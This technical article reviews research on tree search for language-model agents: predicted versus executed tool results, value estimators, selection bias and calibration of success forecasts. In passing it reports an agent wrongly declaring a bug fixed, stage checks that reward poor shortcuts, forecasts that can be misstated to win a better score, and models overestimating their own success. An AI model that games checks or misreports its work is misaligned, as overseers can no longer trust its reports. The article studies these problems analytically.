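In one case, the agent was fixing a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. It edited the code and ran tests that all passed, and the success message misled it into declaring the issue resolved when it wasn't. The judging model had no confirmation that the repair had failed, but it gave a low score because the tests left some cases out. After the search backtracked, the agent wrote tests for those cases. They failed, and the agent used the failures to finish the repair.

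The judging model also made mistakes. In another case, the agent asked to see exactly the code it needed, and the judging model scored the request 0 because it didn't propose any changes. Antoniades and colleagues then wrote separate scoring instructions for searching, planning and editing, and the same request scored 75.

With GPT-4o, search raised the share of resolved issues from 25.7% to 31.0%. Across five models, the average gain was about five percentage points. The paper reports this as a 23% relative improvement, but it divides each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the score without search, as is usual, gives about 30%. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the search could run for up to 100 iterations per issue.

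A search may also find a correct repair but submit an incorrect one. When at least one final candidate was correct, picking the candidate with the highest average score chose a correct repair 73% of the time. A debate between several instances of the model raised this to 84%.

### Long tool sequences in ML-Tool-Bench

*ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tested search on tasks that need 20 or more tool calls. The agent has 61 tools for working with data tables and attempts 15 challenges from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. For each one, it has to load and clean the data, train a model and write a file of predictions.

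Chittepu and colleagues gave each node of the search tree its own storage, because one bad tool call could otherwise ruin a table that every later step depends on. A tool can read anything stored on the path from the root to the current node, but it writes only to the new node. Branches therefore can't damage each other's data, and the search can return to any node without repeating a call.

LATS did badly here. As runs grew longer and the record filled with tables and messages, its judge scored inconsistently, and the search favored failed branches over successful ones. Chittepu and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that checks ten stages in order, such as whether the agent has loaded the training data, removed missing values and written a valid file. The agent can earn a reward for each stage once per run, and only if it has completed the earlier stages. Another version, hierarchical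 search, splits the task into subtasks and gives the agent only the tools for the current one.

They then submitted predictions for six of the challenges to Kaggle's own leaderboards, using GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. These are the medians:

| Method | What guides it | Share of runs that were valid | Leaderboard percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | No search | 0.35 | 0 |
| LATS | A model's judgment | 0.35 | 0 |
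| Search with outcome reward | A check for a trained model or valid file | 0.10 | 0 |
| Search with stage rewards | Checks of ten stages | 0.70 | 18.3 |
| Hierarchical search | Checks of subtasks, with fewer tools | 0.65 | 20.8 |

The outcome check was at least as objective as the stage checks, but it gave no reward until the agent had trained a model, so the search had little to guide it before then. Stage checks can guide the search earlier if someone knows the right stages in advance, but they can still reward poor work. For example, an agent that replaces every missing value with zero passes the check for missing values.

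The comparison with LATS doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the judge, because the other three searches also received written explanations when a stage failed. The result for outcome reward shows that those explanations weren't enough by themselves. In a separate test on five challenges, limiting the tools also raised hierarchical search's share of valid runs from 30% to 80%. An agent that wrote its own code instead of using the 61 tools did better than all five methods.

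### Getting back to an earlier state

Koh and colleagues' agent returns to an earlier state by resetting the website and replaying the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed.

The repeated calls add up quickly. Suppose the agent has taken nine actions and compares five candidates for the tenth. The first candidate takes one call. Each of the other four takes a reset, nine repeated calls and one new call, so the comparison takes 1 + 4 × 10 = 41 calls. Going back to the best candidate takes ten more, unless the agent happened to try it last. Over a run of ten actions with five candidates each, the total is between 230 and 285 calls. An agent that could save and restore its state would need 50, and one that didn't search would need 10. Replay is one likely reason Koh and colleagues' search took about five times as long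 per task as WMA, which predicts results instead.

Replay also relies on the same actions leading to the same state. A page may change between visits, or a tool may return an error the second time. The agent would then continue from a state it never scored. If one of the repeated actions placed an order, the replay could place it again.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent designed around these problems. To return to an earlier page, the agent opens the nearest stable web address in a second browser tab and repeats only the clicks and typing that came after that address. It compares each page with a stored copy. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

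A second tab doesn't protect data on the server, so WebOperator also tries to postpone actions with lasting effects. Before acting, it treats most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as risky. After acting, it checks the network traffic for requests that normally change stored data. If it finds one, it discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current page. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged as risky changed anything, so the check before acting flags more actions than necessary.

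On 155 WebArena tasks, an agent that generated several candidate actions but couldn't backtrack succeeded 54.8% of the time. Adding basic tree search lowered this to 51.6%, and the full WebOperator reached 60.0%. Most of the gain over basic tree search came with better rules for choosing the next action. Checking pages in a second tab added only two successful tasks, which could be chance.

Software agents can sometimes save the state of the whole machine instead. This is difficult with Docker, the usual way to give an agent an isolated workspace, because the standard method for saving a running workspace may lose shared memory or break the links between background processes (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025, *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*). Newer systems avoid some of these problems. *DeltaBox* (2026) restores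 files, memory and the agent's own process within milliseconds. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method, forbids background processes, so it only needs to save the disk and the matching conversation. Neither can reverse an effect outside the machine, such as a purchase.

Even an exact copy of an agent's machine may be a poor place to continue from. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved full snapshots of a coding agent's machine and started new agents from the promising ones. With the same number of tokens, starting afresh succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts and branching from snapshots succeeded in 6. The new agents inherited the machine but not the previous agent's understanding of it, and they often kept working around a mistaken edit. Splitting the tokens between the original run and its branches also left some agents with too few to finish. Snapshots did help on a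 task designed to put the important progress in a database. Agents that started from a snapshot solved it in 4 of 5 attempts, while those that received only the code changes never did.

Zainullina and colleagues avoided having to return to an earlier state. Their agent completes several runs in separate fresh workspaces, and a trained value estimator picks one. On 50 software issues, choosing among ten runs raised the success rate from 22.8% to 37.6%. When the estimator also chose each action before execution, based on its text, the rate reached 44.1%. This approach works when every run has its own copy of the environment, but on a live shopping site, ten complete runs could place ten orders.

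## Predicted and executed results compared on the same candidates

Chae and colleagues compared WMA with a tree search on real pages, but the two agents differed in too many ways to show how much the real pages had helped. Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled test with Seer, their research agent of November 2026. They kept the agents, the number of candidate actions and the value estimator the same, and changed only whether the estimator saw real or predicted results.

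### How Seer chooses an action

Seer adds a simulator and a value estimator to an agent without changing the agent's language model. The agent's two tools are a web search that returns titles, links and snippets, and a page reader that extracts the parts of a page relevant to a stated goal.

To collect training data, Zhou and colleagues used several language models to research questions from outside the test sets. The models made real tool calls, and their runs branched at intermediate points into alternative continuations. The simulator learned from 0.7 million pairs of a call and its real response, including pairs from failed runs, which also show what the tools return. The estimator learned from a million histories labeled with discounted final correctness (γ^(T−t) times the terminal reward, with γ = 0.95). The simulator and the estimator both started as copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a language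 model with 9 billion parameters.

At each turn, the agent's model proposes up to k actions, and the simulator predicts the response to each tool call. For each candidate, the estimator then scores the history with the call and its predicted response added, or with the answer added if the candidate would submit one. Because Seer looks only one action ahead and each candidate's score is fixed, its tree search does little more than find the highest score. Zhou and colleagues kept the search this shallow partly because the estimator was trained only on real histories, so errors in the simulated ones could distort its rankings. The agent then executes the chosen action and adds only the real response to its history.

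The simulator's predictions can be very specific. For a search about a 1919 film advertisement, it predicted the exact title and web address of a blog post that the real search also returned. A model can't work out such an address by reasoning, so the address was presumably in the simulator's training data. If its accuracy depends on memorized pages, it will be least reliable on new or obscure ones. In another case, the agent needed to know which stanza of a poem was indented. The simulator predicted indented lines, but the real page reader had stripped out the indentation. Zhou and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of the simulator's average accuracy.

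With four candidates per turn, Seer raised the GAIA score of an agent built on Qwen3.5-4B from 13.6% to 29.1%. Taking the most common answer from four complete runs raised it only to 21.4%. Seer can also reduce tool calls by detecting when the agent has enough evidence. On a question about how many more layers the language model BERT-base has than the encoder of the original Transformer, the 4B agent answered correctly after 11 tool calls on its own and after 2 with Seer, which compared up to 32 candidates per turn in that run.

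The separate training mattered. When Zhou and colleagues used the agent's own model for simulating and judging, as in RAP, average accuracy over five test sets fell slightly for both agents they tried.

### The GAIA comparison

Zhou and colleagues tested four ways of scoring four candidates per turn. In the two versions with real results, the agent executed all four.

| Agent's model | Real results, prompted scores | Real results, trained estimator | Predicted results, trained estimator | No results, trained estimator |
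|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16.5% | 38.8% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.7% | 45.6% | 35.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 62.1% | 66.0% | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 71.8% | 72.8% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.8% | 71.8% | 76.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 74.8% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-e2b | 26.2% | 31.1% | 30.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-4-e4b | 19.4% | 29.1% | 24.3% | 21.4% |

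With the same estimator, replacing real results with predicted ones lowered accuracy for six agents and raised it for two.

These percentages are based on few questions. All of Seer's GAIA scores are whole multiples of 1/103, and the text-only part of GAIA's validation set has 103 questions, according to the *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). The full set has 165, as *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) notes. One question is therefore worth almost a percentage point. With prediction, the 4B and 9B agents each answered ten fewer questions correctly, and the other four agents whose scores fell answered between one and five fewer. The 397B agent answered five more correctly, and the Qwen3.6 agent three more.

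Even a gap of ten questions may be chance, depending on how many questions the two versions answered differently. If they differed on 20 questions and the version using real results was right on 15 of them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they differed on 30 and that version was right on 20, the figure is about 10%. Gaps of one to five questions are weak evidence about any single agent.

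Averaged across all eight agents, the estimator reached 53.9% with real results and 50.6% with predicted ones. The gap varies so much between agents that an average difference of 3.3 points could arise by chance about one time in eight. Execution probably helped, but by less than the losses of the two small Qwen agents suggest.

Predicting results gave a smaller but more consistent benefit. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher on average with predicted results than with no results. It was higher for seven agents and the same for the eighth. This agrees with what Gu and colleagues found when they removed WebDreamer's simulator.

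Changing the scoring method mattered at least as much as replacing predicted results with real ones. When both used real results, the trained estimator beat prompted scores by 5.2 points on average. More than half of that gain came from the 4B agent, which benefited little from real results when it used prompted scores. It answered 17 questions correctly with those scores and 40 with the estimator.

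The two agents that did better with predicted results were among the three strongest. A strong model's four proposals may all be reasonable, so the choice among them would matter less and the versions would differ mainly by chance. The 397B agent's four scores differ by at most five questions, compared with 23 for the 4B agent.

Each version ran separately and proposed its own actions, so two versions shared a situation only until they first chose differently. This also limits the comparison, and adding more questions wouldn't fix it. A stricter test would score the same fixed set of candidates with and without their results.

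### Prediction noise and judging noise

A score based on a predicted result can be wrong because the prediction is wrong or because the judge misreads it:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + judging error + prediction error

Execution removes only the prediction error. Suppose one action is truly better than another by 0.1, and each source of error is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. After execution, each score has one remaining source of error, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 = 0.141, and the agent picks the better action 76% of the time. With predicted results, each score has two sources of error, so the standard deviation is 0.1 × √4 = 0.2, and the agent picks the better action 69% of the time. Without error it would always pick the better action, so execution recovers only 7 of the 31 percentage points lost to error.

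A more accurate judge helps more with executed results than with predicted ones. If judging noise falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the success rate of the choice rises from 76% to 92% with executed results, but only from 69% to 74% with predicted ones.

In practice the two errors aren't independent. Seer's estimator learned from real histories, so it may be less reliable on invented ones. A simulator might also write results that are more fluent and relevant than real pages, and the judge might then overrate them. In both cases, executing the action also removes some of the judging error.

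Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, ran the stricter kind of test, in which judges saw the same candidates with and without their results. Each candidate was a short program. The judge scored pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, and its accuracy was the share of pairs in which the correct one scored higher. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

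| Task | Program text only | Plus whether it ran | Plus its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (database queries) | 67.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Bird (harder database queries) | 64.3% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 72.1% | 73.2% | 76.5% |

For database queries, most of the improvement came from learning whether the program ran. Chen and colleagues examined 50 of another judge's mistakes on Bird and found that in half of them it had preferred a query that couldn't run, an error that execution always detects. Execution helped much less on the math problems, because a program can run without error and print 42, and the judge still has to work out whether 42 is the right answer.

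Prediction noise may be worst on research questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelWorld*, built an agent that previews the results of its actions in simulated homes and with a robot arm. An image generator predicted each result for the robot arm. But when the agent had to answer questions by looking around, they took the results from the true simulator, because a learned model would have had to infer the information the agent was looking for. Seer's simulator has the same difficulty whenever it predicts the answer to a web search.

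### How accurate a judge has to be

Chen and colleagues also asked how accurate a judge must be before tree search is worth using. They used CodeLlama-13B, a small coding model of that period, to write the programs and compared three ways of using a judge. Re-ranking scores a few complete programs and takes the best. Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds the program one clause or line at a time, completes each partial program several times, and scores the completions.

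The judge's accuracy was controlled by replacing the true score s with 1 − s in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. At an accuracy of 80% or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, it began to beat them. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

Tree search needs a more accurate judge partly because it scores so many candidates. In this simulation, a flipped score gives a completely wrong program the highest possible mark. If the judge is 90% accurate, at least one of 4 such programs gets that mark 34% of the time, and at least one of 32 gets it 97% of the time.

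Judges given real outputs came close to 90% accuracy on database queries, but tree search still did no better than re-ranking. With the GPT-3.5 judge, re-ranking produced correct queries in 67.0% of Spider tasks and tree search in 66.0%. In at least half the cases where re-ranking succeeded and tree search failed, the judge had preferred a wrong program. In the rest, the search had stopped before it found a correct one.

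The 90% threshold comes from short programs written by one old model, so it isn't a general constant for agents. The simulated judges also made random mistakes, whereas a real judge may overrate the same kind of candidate every time. In that case, more searching would find more of those candidates.

### Why the highest score is too high

Picking the action with the highest simulator score favors actions that the simulator overrates, and the same bias arises with any noisy score. Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. If every candidate is worth 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected highest score is about 0.60 with 4 candidates and 0.71 with 32.

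Candidates usually differ in true value, however. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for that case, derived for changes that a model proposes to its own system:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between candidates. κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 draws and 2.07 for 32.

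Suppose the candidates' true values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in their scores has the same standard deviation. Then the scores have a standard deviation σ of 0.141, and true values account for half of their variance (h² = 0.5). Among 4 candidates, the highest-scoring one has an average score of 0.65 and an average true value of 0.57. Among 32, these averages are 0.79 and 0.65. The wider search finds a better action on average, but the score overstates that action's value by twice as much.

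The overstatement can mislead an agent that acts on the size of a score. Koh and colleagues' search, for example, stops early if a page scores high enough. If an agent stops at 0.7, every candidate is worth 0.5, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, at least one candidate passes the threshold by luck 9% of the time with 4 candidates and 52% of the time with 32. Scoring the winner again and using only the new score removes this bias if the errors are random, but not if the judge overrates the same page each time.

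More candidates can also lead to worse choices when good actions are rare. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyzes a search with one correct candidate and many incorrect ones. Scores are noisy, so adding incorrect candidates makes it more likely that one of them will outscore the correct one. Suppose the correct candidate is better by 0.2 and the noise is 0.1. With 3 incorrect candidates, the largest upward error among them averages 0.08, which is too small to close the gap. With 31, it averages 0.21, slightly more than the gap. The analysis gives a search width up to which search is sure to help, though it may still help beyond that.

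### What happened when Seer compared more candidates

Whether more candidates help depends on what they add and how well the agent can choose among them. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) writes the gain over a random choice as a difference:

gain = candidate opportunity − selection loss

Candidate opportunity is how much better the best candidate is than the average one. Selection loss is how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best. Suppose four actions succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so the candidate opportunity is 0.2. If the agent's choices succeed half the time, its selection loss is 0.1 and it does 0.1 better than the average candidate.

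Zhou and colleagues ran Seer with up to 32 predicted candidates per turn. These are its GAIA scores:

| Agent's model | 4 candidates | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.1% | 35.9% | 39.8% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.9% | 38.8% | 42.7% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 62.1% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 68.0% | 68.9% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7% | 76.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
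| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4-e2b | 30.1% | 27.2% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-4-e4b | 24.3% | 30.1% | 34.0% | 36.9% |
| Average | 50.6% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% |

On average, 16 predicted candidates did about as well as 4 executed ones (53.9%), and 32 did slightly better. Prediction may be preferable when each tool call costs money, but local computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates because each one needs a proposal, a simulated response and a score.

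Three small agents, the two smallest Qwen agents and Gemma-4-e4b, account for nearly all the gain from raising the number of candidates from 4 to 32. Each answered 13 to 15 more questions. A small model often proposes poor actions, so more proposals give it a real chance of finding a good one. Qwen3.5-35B answered five fewer questions with 32 candidates, and the 397B agent answered four fewer. When an agent's first proposals are already good, extra candidates may mostly add chances to overrate an action, but losses of this size could also be noise.

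Zhou and colleagues warn against simply using the largest width, 32 candidates, because another width did better in 14 of 40 combinations of agent and test set. But the largest width was best, or tied for best, in the other 26. If width made no difference, that would happen in only about 10, or somewhat more with ties. Choosing the best width after seeing the results also tends to overstate how well it performs, because the scores are noisy. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated this effect for prompts tested on 100 HotpotQA questions. Even if none of nine new prompts were truly better than the original, the best of them would typically appear 2.6 points better.

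To examine the estimator's choices directly, Zhou and colleagues compared them with those of GPT-5.5, which saw the correct answer to each question. The table shows how often both picked the same action, beside the rate for a random pick:

| Candidates | Random pick | 397B agent, GAIA | 122B agent, BrowseComp-200 | 397B agent, XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 40.9% | 30.8% |
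| 8 | 12.5% | 21.1% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues take the decline as a sign that estimator noise matters more with more candidates. But agreement would fall anyway, because matching one pick out of 32 is harder than matching one out of 4. Compared with a random pick, the estimator did better with many candidates on GAIA and BrowseComp-200, a set of 200 hard web-research questions. It did no better than a random pick on GAIA with four candidates, and did worse on XBench-DeepSearch, another research test, with eight or more. The percentages are consistent with small samples. The 30.8%, for example, could be 4 decisions out of 13. A mismatch also isn't always a mistake, since several of 32 proposals may be nearly the same search in different words.

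An agent can instead vary the number of candidates, as ParallelWorld's planner does at each step. In 30 attempts per setting across three robot-arm tasks, the agent succeeded 7 times with no predicted results, 3 times with two candidates per step, 11 times with four, and 22 times when the planner chose the number. Letting the planner choose also took half as long as using four candidates. Chance could explain the differences among the first three counts, but it is unlikely to explain the fourth.

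### Scoring the same call before and after execution

Some agents use scores that take little compute to decide which actions to execute. In *ToolTree* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), one language model scores each tool call before and after execution. The first score uses no simulator and is based only on the task so far, a description of the tool and a draft of the arguments. The second is also based on the tool's output.

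The first score affects how often the search tries the action:

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ · r_pre(s, a) · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here r_pre is the score before execution, Q is the running mean of the scores given after execution, and λ is a constant. An action with a low r_pre gets a smaller exploration bonus, though r_pre matters less as visits accumulate. A call whose r_pre is below a threshold never runs. If the score after execution is too low, the search keeps the result but doesn't build on it.

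With GPT-4o as the agent's model and the same compute limits, ToolTree beat LATS by 2 to 3 points on all five sets of tool-use tasks that Yang and colleagues tried. On GTA, where the agent combines 14 tools, ToolTree scored 66.95 and LATS scored 64.78. Because LATS also executes its candidates, the gain comes from making real calls more selectively. The project page for *ToolTree* (2026) supports this, since the search needed more passes and expanded more nodes without either pruning rule.

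Another way to reduce prediction noise is to let the simulator consult the real environment without changing it. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let a simulator make up to six read-only queries per prediction. To predict what a refund request would return, for instance, it could look up the customer's record, then the account named there, then the policy that applies to that account, using each result to choose the next query. If there are three such steps with ten possibilities at each, four reads are enough, while a simulator that must choose all its queries in advance may need hundreds.

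Li and colleagues had agents complete whole runs against the simulator, choose one, and execute it on the real system. Averaged over three models and eight groups of office and customer-service tasks, a single run succeeded 48% of the time and the best-rated of 16 succeeded 67% of the time. With a simulator that predicted each result in one step from a fixed description, the figures were 13% and 23%. The 35-point gap for single runs can't come from choosing badly, because there was only one run to choose. A bad simulator therefore not only distorts the scores but also leads the agent to plan its next actions around results that the real system would never return.

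Combining four predictions of each result brought the success rate closer to that of runs in the real environment. In the earlier example with two actions, averaging four independent predictions would halve the prediction noise and raise the chance of a correct choice from 69% to 74%, close to the 76% reached by executing the actions. Averaging can't correct an error that all four predictions share.

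Read-only queries are most useful when an action would change something, such as a customer's record. Both of Seer's tools are read-only, so querying the real environment would require the call that Seer is meant to avoid.

An agent could also execute only when its prediction is uncertain. *MLE-World* does this for machine-learning experiments. It also describes an earlier system, ForeAgent, that compares programs in pairs and uses its confidence to select one to run. Zhou and colleagues considered having Seer use more computation on uncertain decisions but didn't test it. Such a rule requires a measure of how reliable each score is, but their estimator was trained only to rank.

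## Calibration, and whether seeing the work improves it

A score that only ranks actions, like Seer's, is enough for some decisions in a search but not others. An estimator is calibrated if its scores match actual success rates, so that about 70% of the situations it scores 0.7 end in success. It discriminates if it scores successes above failures. An estimator that gives every run the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between runs. One that scores every success 0.99 and every failure 0.98 discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated if half the runs fail.

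### Three measures on the same ten runs

Suppose an estimator scores ten runs. It gives six of them 0.9, and three of those succeed. It gives the other four 0.3, and one succeeds.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar size. In each group it takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate, and then it averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

0.6 × |0.9 − 0.5| + 0.4 × |0.3 − 0.25| = 0.26

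The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Lower is better.

(3 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.322

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here, 4 successes and 6 failures make 24 pairs. The success scores higher in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so AUROC is (9 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.625.

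The table compares these predictions with two alternatives for the same runs:

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for six runs, 0.3 for four | 0.26 | 0.322 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 for the same six, 0.25 for the same four | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 for every run | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |

AUROC is the same for the first two rows because it depends only on how the estimates rank the runs. ECE is the same for the last two, although the last row contains no information about individual runs. The Brier score differs across all three. If the true probability is p and the estimator outputs c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no estimator can reduce it. The second is zero only when c equals p.

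An agent can make a new forecast after every action. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proposes scoring each forecast against the final outcome, so that the correct forecast at each step is the state value V(s). The paper also shows that if an evaluator averages a run's forecasts and scores only the average, an agent can get a better score by misstating the individual forecasts.

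### Which decisions need calibrated numbers

Choosing among the actions at one node requires only ranking them correctly. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) offer evidence from choosing among finished runs. They trained several versions of a model that judges software repairs without running tests, and used each to pick one of 32 runs per issue. For runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the judges' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, but the success rate of the chosen runs ranged only from 69.4% to 71.8%. The success rate was 71.0% with the best-calibrated judge and 70.6% with the worst-calibrated.

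Calibration can matter more in training than in picking runs, because the size of a score determines how strongly it changes the model. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were about equally good at picking runs. When they used the judges' scores as training rewards, one judge produced steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse. The second judge's ECE was about three times as high, but its AUROC was also 0.095 lower, so poor calibration may not be the only cause.

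Even for choosing actions, a high AUROC can mislead if the runs come from many tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two software issues ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its issue's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but only 0.5 within either issue, because every run of the same issue gets the same score. A search compares actions within one task, so this predictor would not help it choose between them.

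Putting scores in the right order is also not enough when a search averages them during backup. Suppose branch A has two scores of 0.6, and branch B has scores of 1.0 and 0.1. A has the higher mean, 0.60 to 0.55. Squaring every score preserves their order, but B then has the higher mean, 0.51 to 0.36.

Stopping rules depend directly on the scores. LiteSearch, a method tested in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026), ends its search when an answer scores above 0.9. If only 60% of such answers are right, 40% of these stops return a wrong answer. The way a search divides its budget among nodes can also depend on the scores. The search in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) begins by choosing nodes roughly in proportion to their scores, and favors high scores more strongly as its budget runs down. Two nodes with true values of 0.40 and 0.20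 should at first be chosen in a ratio of about 2 to 1. If both scores are 0.40 too high, the ratio falls to about 4 to 3.

Calibration matters most when a search mixes estimates with real rewards. An error shared by two estimates cancels out when they are compared, but it doesn't cancel when an estimate is compared with a known value. Suppose an estimator scores an unfinished branch 0.77 when its true value is 0.22, and another branch has a known value of 0.50. The search chooses the unfinished branch, which lowers its chance of success by 28 percentage points.

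### Estimates before, during and after the work

A gap of that size is realistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that when one copy of Gemini 3 Pro attempted software repairs, other copies estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% of the repairs succeeded. They tested three models this way on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software issues whose repairs average 107 changed lines in about four files.

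Before the work, the judge saw the task and could read the existing code. During the work, it saw the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes) and could read the changed code. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a version of this last review in which the judge had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. These are the average predictions:

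| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The next table gives AUROC, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them:

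| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After 25% of steps | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| After 50% of steps | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After 75% of steps | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

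The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. *Blind Spots* (2026) also found it in newer models, which were asked to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The worst, the small Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points.

The evidence that judges discriminate worse after seeing the patch is much weaker. AUROC was lower after the work than before for all three models, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If seeing the patch made no difference and the models were independent, all three results would point this way one time in eight. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the judge from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a judge gave a 45% chance of success before the work because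 the repair depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. After the work, a judge found the patch's logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Confidence usually fell during the work, in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but the fall was a poor guide to the outcome. Average confidence in successful runs stayed within 0.05 of average confidence in failed runs. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (0.46) than in runs that failed (0.38). An agent that abandoned a run whenever confidence dropped would therefore have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

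These falls also show that ECE can make an estimator look better than it is. GPT's ECE was lowest, at 0.19, after 75% of the steps, when its AUROC was 0.53. Its average prediction had moved closer to the true success rate, but its predictions barely separated successes from failures.

Asking the judge to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a one-line patch that added a missing field to a search failed after the ordinary judge had given it an 85% chance of success. The judge looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

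Asking GPT for bugs lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on successful patches (0.11) and failed ones (0.12). Gemini's estimates fell by 0.05 on successful patches and 0.18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16. The larger drops on failed patches suggest that these two judges found real faults, but the difference between the drops is not statistically significant for either judge.

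None of the judges could run tests. After the work, they saw the agent's action, the patch, but not the result of executing it. The study therefore shows that reading a patch is a poor substitute for checking it, not that checked outcomes are uninformative. An agent's own tests can also miss the bug, as in the SymPy case, so *ExecCritic* (2026), a system for software repair, has a separate agent write the tests.

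### When the agent sees what its actions returned

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the agent doing the work to estimate its chance of success after every tool call, when it had seen the results of its actions so far. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked software issues. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. Four models' estimates separated successes from failures significantly better after the models submitted their answers than after the first step.

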